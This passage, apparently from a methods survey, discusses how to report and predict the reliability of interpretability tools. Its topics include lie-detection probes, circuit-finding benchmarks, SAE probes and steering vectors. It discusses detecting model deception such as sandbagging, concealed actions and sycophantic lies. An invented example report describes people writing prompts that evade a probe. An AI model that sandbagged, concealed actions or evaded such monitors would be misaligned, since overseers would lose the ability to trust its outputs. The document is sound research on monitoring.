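The lowest group average depends on how the team groups the scores. It is 0.70 if the team groups them by kind of lie, but 0.82 (for model B) if it groups them by target model, which looks much less alarming. Neither average shows that the lowest single score is 0.52. A team should choose its groups before seeing the scores, or report both groupings.

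The threshold also needs a justification, because lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 would cut the share of unusable cells from 30% to 15%. Published thresholds, such as the tentative 0.8 for overlap between circuits, are only conventions. It would be better to base the threshold on how much harm missed lies would do in the planned use.

The last two figures are both 30%, but only three of the six cells behind each are the same. On concealed actions, the probe scores around 0.91, which is comfortably usable, but the baseline beats it in three of the four models. On deliberate underperformance in models A and B, the probe falls short of the threshold but beats the baseline. Readers deciding whether to adopt the probe need the comparison with the baseline, and those already using it need to know where it is too weak to trust.

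### The figures on a published benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same tasks and target models. Its circuit localization track tests how well a method finds the parts of a model that carry out a task, and its causal variable localization track tests how well a method finds where an activation stores a particular quantity.

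The four tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy set and a challenge set. The target models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, and a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Some cells are empty, mostly because the smaller models cannot do the harder tasks.

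The circuit track scores a method over many circuit sizes at once. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, the circuit-model distance is

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

A score of 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues estimate the integral from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. A method that recovered nothing until it included the whole model would score about 0.75, because the estimated distance would stay at 1 up to half the edges and then fall in a straight line to 0 at all of them. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75, so they recover almost nothing.

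The smallest circuits hardly affect this measure. A method scores only about 0.01 lower if its circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges recover nothing, even though those circuits are the easiest for a person to study.

Information flow routes, one of the methods, keeps an edge if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, without testing what happens when the edge is disabled. Its scores on Llama-3.1 show how an average can mislead.

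| Task | Information flow routes | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| MCQA | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| ARC, easy | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The information flow routes method scores higher than random circuits on average but lower on two of the five tasks. About two thirds of its total lead comes from arithmetic. The random scores are averages over three seeds, so the gap of 0.02 on the ARC challenge set could be chance, but the gap of 0.09 on IOI is less likely to be.

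The next table applies most of the seven figures to all 11 cells of the four language models. EAP and its two integrated-gradients variants (EAP-IG) estimate each edge's effect from gradients. One variant takes its steps between the two prompts' inputs, and the other between the activations at each layer. A higher CMD is worse. A tenth of 11 cells is barely more than one, so the table shows the single worst cell instead of an average over the worst tenth.

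| Figure | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | Information flow routes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.606 | 0.724 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 90th percentile | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Worst cell | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Worst target model, on average | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Cells above 0.10 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
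| Cells losing to random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 11 | – |

Random circuits have the smallest standard deviation because they fail almost equally everywhere. A low standard deviation is therefore worth reporting only when the mean is also good.

Mueller and colleagues correctly conclude that the inputs variant of EAP-IG performs best on average, but its lead over plain EAP comes from one cell, IOI in Qwen, where it scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. Without that cell, EAP would have the better mean, 0.068 against 0.073. EAP's better worst case also comes from one cell, the ARC challenge set on Llama. The activations variant is best or tied for best among the three methods in seven of the 11 cells, but it has the worst mean because it does badly on both ARC sets in Llama. A user who works on ARC-like questions in a large model should probably start with EAP, and one who works on IOI should start with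 either variant of EAP-IG.

On the causal variable track, one can report a method's average score over layers or its score at the best layer, and Mueller and colleagues report both. The score is the share of tests in which the model gives the expected answer. For example, to find where a model stores the carried 1 in 17 + 25, the experimenter replaces part of the activation with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If that part holds the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

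Distributed alignment search learns directions using labelled examples. For the variable that holds the final answer to easy ARC questions in Gemma, it averages 88% across layers and reaches 94% at its best layer. Replacing the entire activation averages only 63% but reaches 100% at its best layer. Ranking by best layer would put the second method first, even though it doesn't locate the answer within the activation. If the answer is stored there, replacing everything will move it too.

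### Missing cells and one bad cell

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest based on this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. No method had a score for every cell, possibly because of limits on memory or computing time.

Gaps like these make averages hard to compare. One team's strongest ensemble, which averages the edge scores of four methods, has CMD scores for only three cells, all in the two smallest models. Its mean is 0.03, while EAP-IG with inputs averages 0.068 over 11 cells. But on the same three cells, EAP-IG with activations also averages 0.03. A fair comparison uses only cells where both methods have scores, and should state how many there are.

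Another entry resamples the training data and discards edges that help on some samples and hurt on others. It scores between 0.01 and 0.08 in eight cells, averaging 0.034, and 0.45 in the ninth, MCQA on Llama. Its overall mean of 0.08 is more than twice the average of the eight good cells and far below the score of the bad one. Neither the median nor the worst score alone would show both the failure and the eight good results, so the clearest report here is the eight-cell average with the exception named.

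That failure also needs checking. The hidden test set for MCQA has only 50 questions, compared with 1,000 for IOI, and the method had 110 training questions. On the benchmark's other measure, which rewards circuits for favouring the right answer, the same entry beats EAP-IG with inputs in this cell, at 1.22 against 1.05. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall because the best method depends on the measure.

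The target model can matter as much as the task. An entry that scores whole paths through the network instead of single edges reaches 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen.

### Counting wins over 113 datasets

With enough datasets, almost any method will outperform the alternatives on at least one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined whether such wins have any value for sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes. They collected 113 classification datasets, on topics from front-page headlines to basketball players, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe used only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

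Their test imitates a researcher choosing a tool:

1. Train all the baseline classifiers on a dataset and pick the one with the best AUROC on validation data.
2. Record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Repeat with the SAE probes added to the choice.
4. Compare the two test results, averaged over the datasets.

With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. The probe didn't change on the other 99 datasets, so switching to SAE probes must have lowered the average score on those 14. Someone who reported only that the procedure picked SAE probes on 14 datasets could have presented those datasets as a niche where SAE probes are useful.

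Choosing the winner on test data would have created a false gain. Suppose five baselines and six SAE probes are all equally good, and each measured score has an independent error of 0.03. On average, the best of five would score about 0.035 above the true value, and the best of all eleven about 0.048. Adding the SAE probes would seem to help by 0.013, only because the best score was picked from more candidates. Errors on a shared test set tend to be correlated, which would shrink the false gain but not remove it.

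Kantamneni and colleagues also made the task harder by using fewer examples or an uneven mix of classes. SAE probes were then selected on up to 40 datasets, still without a meaningful average gain. They also compared one SAE probe with logistic regression in tests with wrong training labels and in tests with altered test data, such as text in another language, and the SAE probe did no better. The study covers only SAEs from 2024 and their use in probing, so it doesn't show whether newer SAEs help or whether SAEs are worth using for other purposes. Its method of comparison would work for any new tool, because it measures what the tool adds to existing ones.

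### A contest ranked by the mean

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) is the rules page for a lie-detection contest that ranked entries by average AUROC over all hidden test datasets. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that entered the contest, published scores on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, for three families of target model. The table shows three of the organisers' baselines and the group's best detector.

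| Detector | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the text | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.758 |
| Probe averaged over tokens | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 | 0.644 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 | 0.632 |
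| EleutherAI's detector | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 | 0.945 |

The text reader is excellent on Iris, with a mean score of 0.961, and close to guessing on Notus, with a mean of 0.556. Its overall mean of 0.758 makes it look like a mediocre detector, though none of its six scores is within 0.14 of that value. Reporting the two dataset means instead would avoid this confusion and add only one number.

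The choice of measure also affected the ranking. The contest ranked entries by balanced accuracy for three weeks before switching to AUROC. The probe averaged over tokens beats the follow-up probe on AUROC but loses on balanced accuracy, 0.538 to 0.555. Both rankings are correct, because only balanced accuracy depends on where the threshold is set.

Al Zami and colleagues compared the 30 published entries on eight of the ten hidden datasets. The top entry averaged 0.868, but no entry scored above 0.610 on statements from the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower. The top entry therefore averaged at least (8 × 0.868 − 0.610) / 7, or about 0.90, on the other seven datasets. Someone who wanted to catch lies of the kind told in that game couldn't tell from the overall average that the detector does much worse on them.

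The organisers still had good reason not to rank by the lowest score. The game dataset has 200 lies and 200 honest answers, so the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.03. The best entry beat guessing by less than four standard errors, and ranking 30 entries within that range would have rewarded luck. A contest needs a single number to award prizes, but it can also publish each entry's score on every dataset.

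### The case for and against reporting the worst cell

The worst cell's score matters most to developers who face an attacker or do not yet know which kinds of lie will be common. Researchers can also use it to decide what to investigate next, because examining a cell that scored 0.52 can uncover a wrong label or a misleading cue that they would have missed if they had seen only an average of 0.85.

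However, the lowest of several measured scores is biased downwards. Suppose every task has a true score of 0.85 and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The expected lowest score is

0.85 − c × 0.03

where c depends only on the number of tasks. It is 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Tasks tested | Expected lowest score | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|
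| 5 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The method is equally good in every row, but its lowest score tends to fall as a team tests more tasks. A team that reports only the lowest score could therefore improve it by testing fewer tasks. The lowest score also varies more between repetitions than the mean does. With ten such tasks, its standard deviation is about 0.018, compared with 0.009 for the mean.

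Some of the fall is real. If true scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest true score will be about 0.70 among ten tasks and 0.60 among a hundred, because the larger benchmark includes tasks on which the method is weaker. Whether the fall is real or an artefact, comparing the worst cells of two methods is unfair to the second if the first was tested on ten tasks and the second on a hundred.

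Retesting the lowest cells on fresh data is the simplest remedy. Let s be the measurement error and τ the standard deviation of the true scores. If both roughly follow normal distributions, a cell that first scored y should score on average

mean + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (y − mean)

when someone tests it again. If the tasks do not really differ, τ is 0 and the cell that scored 0.80 should return to 0.85. In the table of 20 cells, the standard deviation is 0.13 and the error about 0.03, so the fraction is about 0.95 and the cell that scored 0.52 should come back at about 0.54. That weakness is almost certainly real. The retest score should stand on its own, since averaging it with the first score would bring back part of the bias. It also helps to retest the three or four lowest cells, because the cell that scored lowest may not be the one with the lowest true score.

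The other remedy is to report a low quantile with an interval. As a benchmark grows, a quantile stabilizes instead of falling indefinitely. But a quantile far into the tail needs many cells. If cells were independent draws from a larger population, the chance that all n of them lie above its 10th percentile would be 0.9ⁿ. For 20 cells this is 12%, so the data alone cannot give a lower limit for the 10th percentile with 97.5% confidence. That takes at least 36 cells. Twenty cells are enough to give an interval for the 25th percentile. In the example, that percentile is 0.77, and its interval runs from the second-lowest score to the tenth-lowest, or 0.64 to 0.90. Cells that share a target model or a kind of lie are not independent, so the interval should be wider still.

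### Observed, searched-for and proven worst cases

An observed worst case is the lowest score among the cells tested. In a deliberate search, people or an optimiser look for inputs on which the method fails. Search usually finds lower scores, but the true worst case may be lower still. A weak search can make a method look more reliable than it is, so the figure means little without details of the search, such as the number of attempts and whether the searcher could see the probe's scores. Failures found by search also need a new test, because some of the many noisy scores searched will be low by chance.

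A proven bound covers every case in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. A linear probe provides a small example. If its weight vector w has length ‖w‖, then changing an activation from x to x′ changes the score by at most

|w·x′ − w·x| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖

With ‖w‖ = 2 and a score 0.5 above the threshold, no change in the activation shorter than 0.25 can turn off the alarm. This proof doesn't show whether a new kind of lie would change the activation by less than 0.25, which an operator would want to know.

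*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes research towards more useful bounds. It starts from the premise that every readable account of a network leaves something out. When researchers enlarge an SAE, for example, one feature for scientists may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Someone who works with the single feature needs to know how much the missing detail could change the model's behaviour.

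The proposal borrows renormalisation from physics. Physicists average out the finest details of a system, then adjust the remaining description so that it still predicts large-scale measurements. As they repeat this, some quantities grow and others shrink, and physicists can ignore those that shrink. The hope is to do the same for networks and to put a limit on the effect of whatever the description discards.

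This plan does not yet provide such a limit for any language model. Physical systems have a natural scale, such as distance, while a language model has several candidates, including length of context and patterns of correlation between activations. Greenspan and colleagues aim for guarantees "or at least diagnostics", and they do not claim that networks obey the physics exactly. Even with a bound on discarded detail, bounding a lie detector's AUROC would require a further argument linking the two. For now, anyone reporting on a probe or a circuit will nearly always have to write "none" under proven bounds.

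### Naming both the model and the method

Some reports attribute stability to a model, as in "this network gives consistent explanations". Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that such claims are invalid unless they name the explanation method or hold across several. They tested three image classifiers that diagnose chest X-rays, using two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to draw heat maps of the regions behind each diagnosis before and after the networks' final fine-tuning. They scored stability as the overlap between the before and after maps, calculated like the Jaccard index, on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

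| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under the other method. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap drops from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with the other method. A company that published only the LayerCAM result would make InceptionV3 look too stable.

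Elangovan and Ting describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but ResNet50V2 comes last by both methods. When the variance of the six averages is split as it was earlier for tasks and models, the network accounts for about 82%, the method for 13% and their interaction for 5%. Stability therefore depends partly on the network in this experiment. The interaction matters for choosing between InceptionV3 and DenseNet201, which are close, but it doesn't move ResNet50V2 out of last place. With only three networks and two methods, these shares could easily differ in other experiments.

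Elangovan and Ting's practical advice is better supported than their paper's title. They ask that a claim based on one method be limited to that method, which takes only a few extra words. They do not require different methods to agree, since the methods measure different things. The circuit that researchers find can depend on the discovery method and its settings, so "this model has a stable circuit for IOI" is incomplete without them.

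### An example report

The report below uses the 20 cells from the start of this section. The details of the method, the recall figures, the retests and the search are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe reaches an AUROC of at least 0.80 on five kinds of lie in models A to D. |
| Result | The claim holds in 14 of 20 cells and fails in 6. |
| Method and settings | Logistic regression on the middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. We trained it on 500 instruction pairs and fixed all settings before testing. |
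| Data | Each cell has 100 lies and 100 honest answers. The standard error is about 0.03, rising to 0.04 near an AUROC of 0.5. |
| All scores | See the attached table of 20 cells, with the baseline. No cells are missing. |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.85 and 0.13, with equal weight for each cell. |
| Low end | The 10th percentile is 0.64 and the worst tenth averages 0.58. The 25th percentile is 0.77 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.90, treating cells as independent). |
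| Worst groups | By kind of lie, deliberate underperformance (0.70). By target model, model B (0.82). |
| Threshold | We chose 0.80 before testing, as the lowest score at which reviewing flagged answers would save staff time. |
| Baseline | A language model reading the text averages 0.80. It beats the probe in 6 cells, including 3 of the 4 for concealed actions. |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | The mean is 46%. Recall is below 10% in 5 cells, all of them for denied knowledge or deliberate underperformance. |
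| Observed worst case | Denied knowledge in model B, at 0.52. |
| Retest on fresh data | We retested the three lowest cells with 200 new answers each. Their scores went from 0.52 to 0.55, from 0.64 to 0.67 and from 0.66 to 0.63. |
| Deliberate search | Two people spent ten hours each writing prompts to evade the probe in model A, and could see its scores. On 200 fresh answers to their best prompt, its AUROC was 0.44. |
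| Proven bound | None. |
| A new kind of lie | The 95% prediction interval is 0.14 to above 0.99. Five kinds of lie are too few to say more. |
| Not tested | Other target models, later versions of these four, languages other than English, and lies spread over several answers. |

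## Predicting where a method will fail

Measured scores cover only the cases that someone has tested. For other cases, a user needs a predictor, meaning something easy to measure that correlates with failure. Some predictors estimate how well a method will work on a whole task or target model, which helps a developer decide whether to use it there. Others flag individual inputs, while the method is running, on which to distrust it.

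A predictor can forecast how often a method will fail on a dataset without identifying the inputs on which it will fail. Suppose a steering vector moves 5% of inputs the wrong way on one dataset and 45% on another. A predictor that only detects whether an input comes from the second dataset forecasts that dataset's failure rate well, but it can't identify which 45% of the inputs will go wrong.

### How to test a predictor

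A predictor meant for new tasks needs to be tested on tasks that played no part in choosing or fitting it. Holding out some inputs from every task is not enough, because the predictor could learn how hard each task is from the remaining inputs. Likewise, a predictor meant for new target models needs to be tested on models that played no part in choosing or fitting it. When the scores come from training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another, holding out a dataset means removing every pair that includes it. With ten datasets, that is 18 of the 90 ordered pairs.

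The forecast should also beat the simplest alternative, which is to guess the average of the tasks already measured. If yᵢ is the true score on held-out task i, ŷᵢ the forecast and ȳ that average, then

skill = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than guessing the average has a skill of 0. Suppose the shares of anti-steerable inputs on four held-out datasets are 10%, 25%, 35% and 50%, and earlier datasets averaged 30%. Forecasts of 15%, 20%, 40% and 40% have squared errors that sum to 175, compared with 850 for guessing 30% each time, so their skill is 1 − 175/850, or 0.79. Forecasts of 40%, 55%, 65% and 80% correlate perfectly with the true values, but each is 30 points too high, so their skill is −3.2. A high correlation shows that a predictor can rank tasks, but a developer with a fixed limit on failures also needs the forecast values to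 be accurate.

The usual test for single inputs is to discard the most suspicious ones first and plot the error rate among the rest. The table shows these error rates for a made-up vector that moves 30 of 100 inputs the wrong way.

| Inputs kept | Failure rate, useless sign | Failure rate, good sign | Failure rate, perfect sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 80 | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
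| 60 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 | 30% | 5% | 0% |

Discarding the 40 of 100 inputs without the good sign avoids 24 failures but also gives up 16 successes. If a success does an amount of good g and a failure does an amount of harm l, using the method on an input does more good than harm on average only when the chance of failure is below g / (g + l). When a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, the limit is 25%.

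### Two predictors for steering vectors

Braun looked for predictors in the training activations, which the experimenter has to collect anyway to build the vector. If dᵢ is the activation difference from training question i, directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and their mean, the steering vector v:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

A two-dimensional example shows why low agreement is a bad sign.

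| | Differences from four questions | Steering vector | Cosines with the vector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent dataset | (4, 1), (4, −1), (5, 0), (3, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.97, 0.97, 1, 1 | 0.99 |
| Scattered dataset | (5, 0), (0, 5), (−3, −1), (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71, 0.71, −0.89, 0.71 | 0.31 |

In the scattered dataset, the average vector doesn't point along any of the four differences, and it points nearly opposite to the third. If the model treats new questions like these four, adding the vector will push about a quarter of them away from the target answer. The differences also partly cancel, so the average vector has a length of only 1.4, while the differences have an average length of 3.8.

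Braun's other predictor is the separation between the two classes of activation along the steering direction. It requires projecting every activation onto v. With m⁺ and m⁻ for the average projections of the two classes, and s⁺ and s⁻ for their standard deviations, the discriminability index is

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √[(s⁺² + s⁻²) / 2]

If the classes' average projections onto v are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ is 1, and a random activation from the target class projects further along v than a random one from the other class only 76% of the time.

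Across 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat, those with higher agreement or separation had larger average steering effects and a smaller share of anti-steerable inputs. The rank correlations of both predictors with both outcomes were statistically significant, but with this many datasets even a weak correlation can be significant. Any rank correlation above about 0.33 passes the 5% threshold, and a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to only about 11% of the variance in ranks.

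The link with reversals is more convincing than the link with the average effect. Braun steered with each vector at its original length, and high agreement makes a vector longer, so stronger steering could explain part of the link with the average effect. It would not so easily explain why fewer inputs move the wrong way. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length and repeating the comparison would show how much vector length contributes to each link.

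Adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better on the whole. The added text is similar across the positive prompts and across the negative ones, so it probably adds a shared component to all the differences, whether or not that component helps with steering. Agreement may therefore be useful for ranking datasets whose prompts are built the same way, but if it rises after a developer changes how the prompts are built, the vector has not necessarily become more reliable.

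Good separation along some other direction is weaker evidence. Braun also fitted two standard linear classifiers to the activations, and both separated the classes almost completely, even on datasets that were hard to steer. But the classifiers were evaluated on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and each activation had 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups, even random ones, so perfect separation of its training data doesn't indicate that steering will work.

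By the standard above, Braun's evidence is suggestive. Braun tested on 500 questions per dataset, separate from the training questions, but did not forecast scores for held-out datasets or compare forecasts with the average. All the results come from one model answering multiple-choice questions, where measuring the failure rate directly takes only two short runs per question. A predictor would save more work in free text, where each measurement requires whole responses and a judge, but nobody has shown that these two predictors work there.

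### From datasets to single inputs

Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, build on d′ to choose the layer at which to steer and to predict success on individual inputs. The index itself describes a whole dataset, so flagging an input requires a quantity that belongs to that input. One candidate is the position of its activation a along the steering direction:

κ = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

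Here μ is the midpoint between the two class averages. Braun scales κ so that its average is 1 for activations with the target answer and −1 for those with the opposite answer. Adding the vector at strength 1 raises κ by exactly 2. An input that starts at −1 therefore ends at 1, but one that starts at −3 only reaches −1, which is still the average for the opposite answer. This fits the finding in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that, in the most common type of failure, the activation already pointed away from the steering direction.

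Position is a more natural predictor of whether the answer will change than of whether the input is anti-steerable. The vector moves every activation by the same amount along v, even for anti-steerable inputs, so the reversal must come from how later layers respond. Predicting reversals would probably require taking those layers into account.

### When the prompt changes

A vector may also fail because the user applies it to prompts unlike those that produced it. Tan and colleagues built vectors on ordinary prompts and tested them on prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. In other tests, the system prompt encouraged the behaviour and the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse. They divided the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector built for the new prompts:

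relative steerability = s(old vector, new prompts) / s(new vector, new prompts)

If the old vector has a slope of 1.2 on the new prompts and a vector built for those prompts has a slope of 2.0, the ratio is 0.6. As with faithfulness, the ratio means little when the denominator is close to zero, which happens for behaviours that no vector can steer.

Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the old and new prompts. A user can measure this similarity without any steering, by running the model on both sets of prompts and comparing how strongly it favours the target answer. But Tan and colleagues found that similarity predicts transfer only "somewhat". They also point out that people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show, and in those cases this measure gives the least reason to expect good transfer.

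Steerability on the original prompts is another predictor and is easier to obtain. It correlated with steerability on the new prompts for both models, though more strongly for Llama than for Qwen. The variation in steerability between inputs also carried over reasonably well to the new prompts. A useful test of behavioural similarity would therefore measure how much it improves a forecast that already uses steerability on the original prompts.

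### Comparing probe directions

For probes, the task-level forecast is how well a probe trained on one kind of lie will detect another. An obvious approach is to train a second probe on the new kind and calculate the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this gives too much weight to dimensions in which the activations barely vary. Such dimensions can dominate the cosine although they have almost no influence on the probes' scores. Their alternative weights each dimension using Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations on the new task:

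weighted cosine = uᵀΣw / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(wᵀΣw))

Suppose the two probes have weights u = (1, 3) and w = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. If the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes rank most cases alike because nearly all the variation is in the first dimension, where their weights are equal.

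On ten datasets about truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC on the new task, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. AUROC varied widely. For example, probes trained on five kinds of true and false statements worked well on one another's data, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers.

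A follow-up study, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the test on two more models, at other layers and on tasks such as classifying gender. R² was above 0.93 every time, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. The paper also derives why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes on the new task, divided by their pooled standard deviation. This is d′ with its sign kept. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the classes are equally large, and the new task's own probe separates them very well, then

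AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

weighted cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both formulas depend only on s, and they flatten out at similar rates.

| s | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cosine | −0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| AUROC | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The derivation also shows the weakness of the weighted cosine as a predictor. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new task. If the new task's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores nearly match the labels, so the weighted cosine is close to the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels. That correlation measures how well the old probe works on the new task, which is what the user wanted to predict.

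Al Zami and colleagues raise this objection after testing the measure themselves. They built lie-detecting directions from ten families of role-play questions and used the measure to predict how well each direction would transfer to each dataset. In this preregistered test, the weighted cosine had an R² of 0.675, clearly better than the ordinary cosine's 0.405 but far below the 0.98 of the original study. They also applied the measure to ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. The weighted cosine reached 0.82 and the ordinary one 0.19, but simply correlating each probe's scores with the labels reached 0.93.

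The weighted cosine needs labelled examples from the task in question, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up. Anyone who has such examples can run the old probe on them and calculate its AUROC directly, so the weighted cosine is a good way to describe how probes relate to each other but hardly a forecast. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction with a method that needs no labels. That would make the measure a forecast, but the idea has not been tested.

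The close relationship between weighted cosine and AUROC assumes equal numbers of lies and honest answers, but in real monitoring, lies are usually rare. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 has a weighted cosine of about 0.71 on balanced data, but by the same theory only about 0.2 if 1% of answers are lies. Further training can also change how different kinds of lie relate to each other, so a similarity measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

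An operator with two probes for the same kind of lie can use the formula without labels, by correlating the probes' scores on new data. If lies are reasonably common in that data and the correlation is close to zero, the probes cannot both be working well. A high correlation is less informative, because both probes could be responding to the same misleading cue.

### Reconstruction error as a reason not to steer

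SAEs come with a warning sign of their own, since anyone can measure how badly an SAE rebuilds a particular activation. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used this to decide when to steer CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text labels. Their method amplifies whichever SAE features are active on an image. Before a final rescaling, it changes the activation x to

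x + α(x − b) + αε

where b is roughly the average activation, α is the strength and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error, the rebuilt activation minus the original. The middle term exaggerates what makes the image unusual. The last term is unwanted, and its size depends on the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = ‖ε‖² / ‖x − μ‖²

where μ is the average activation. The unwanted term is √FVU times as long as the useful one, if b is close to μ. For an FVU of 0.21, typical of one dataset, that is 46%. For an FVU of 1.93, typical of another, it is 139%, so the error outweighs the intended change.

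Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on images from CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200 (a set of bird photographs), then tested it on those datasets and six others. They used unlabelled images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet to set a limit on FVU, and ran images above the limit through CLIP without steering. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the limit set so that 99% of those unlabelled images fell within it.

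| Dataset | No steering | Steering every image | Steering below the limit | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.63 | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 59.73 | 58.65 | 98.6% |
| CUB-200 | 51.76 | 48.81 | 51.79 | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.1% |
| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.06 | 80.70 | 0.9% |
| Flower102 | 63.70 | 64.11 | 64.34 | 22.7% |
| Caltech101 | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.76 | 23.8% |
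| SUN | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.92 | 7.0% |
| EuroSAT | 31.61 | 30.76 | 31.57 | 85.5% |

The last six datasets are a proper held-out test, because neither the SAE nor the limit depended on them. Steering every image would have lowered accuracy by 6 points on Aircraft and on SUN, and the limit prevented both losses. It also blocked most steering on Caltech101, where steering would have helped, but this reduced the gain by only about 1 point. The limit is therefore a good choice for a user who cares mainly about avoiding harm.

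The benefit looks smaller compared with never steering on a new dataset, which requires no calculation and would have left accuracy unchanged. Averaged over the six new datasets, steering below the limit gained 0.2 points, while steering every image lost 1.9. Training a separate SAE on unlabelled images from each dataset improved accuracy on all nine, so a user who can collect such images has a better option than abstaining.

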